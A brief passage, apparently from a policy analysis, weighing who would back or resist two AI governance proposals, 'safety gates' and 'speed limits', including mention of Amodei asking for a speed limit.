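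Safety gates would probably attract lawmakers angry about the recent hacking incidents and developers confident that they could pass. Companies with weaker safety teams would resist them, as would people who share Westover's fear of a meaningless stamp of approval. Speed limits should appeal most to people who fear AI that improves itself, and to institutions that can't keep up. Their natural opponents are the companies closest to automating their own research, though Amodei, who runs one of those companies, is asking for a speed limit.
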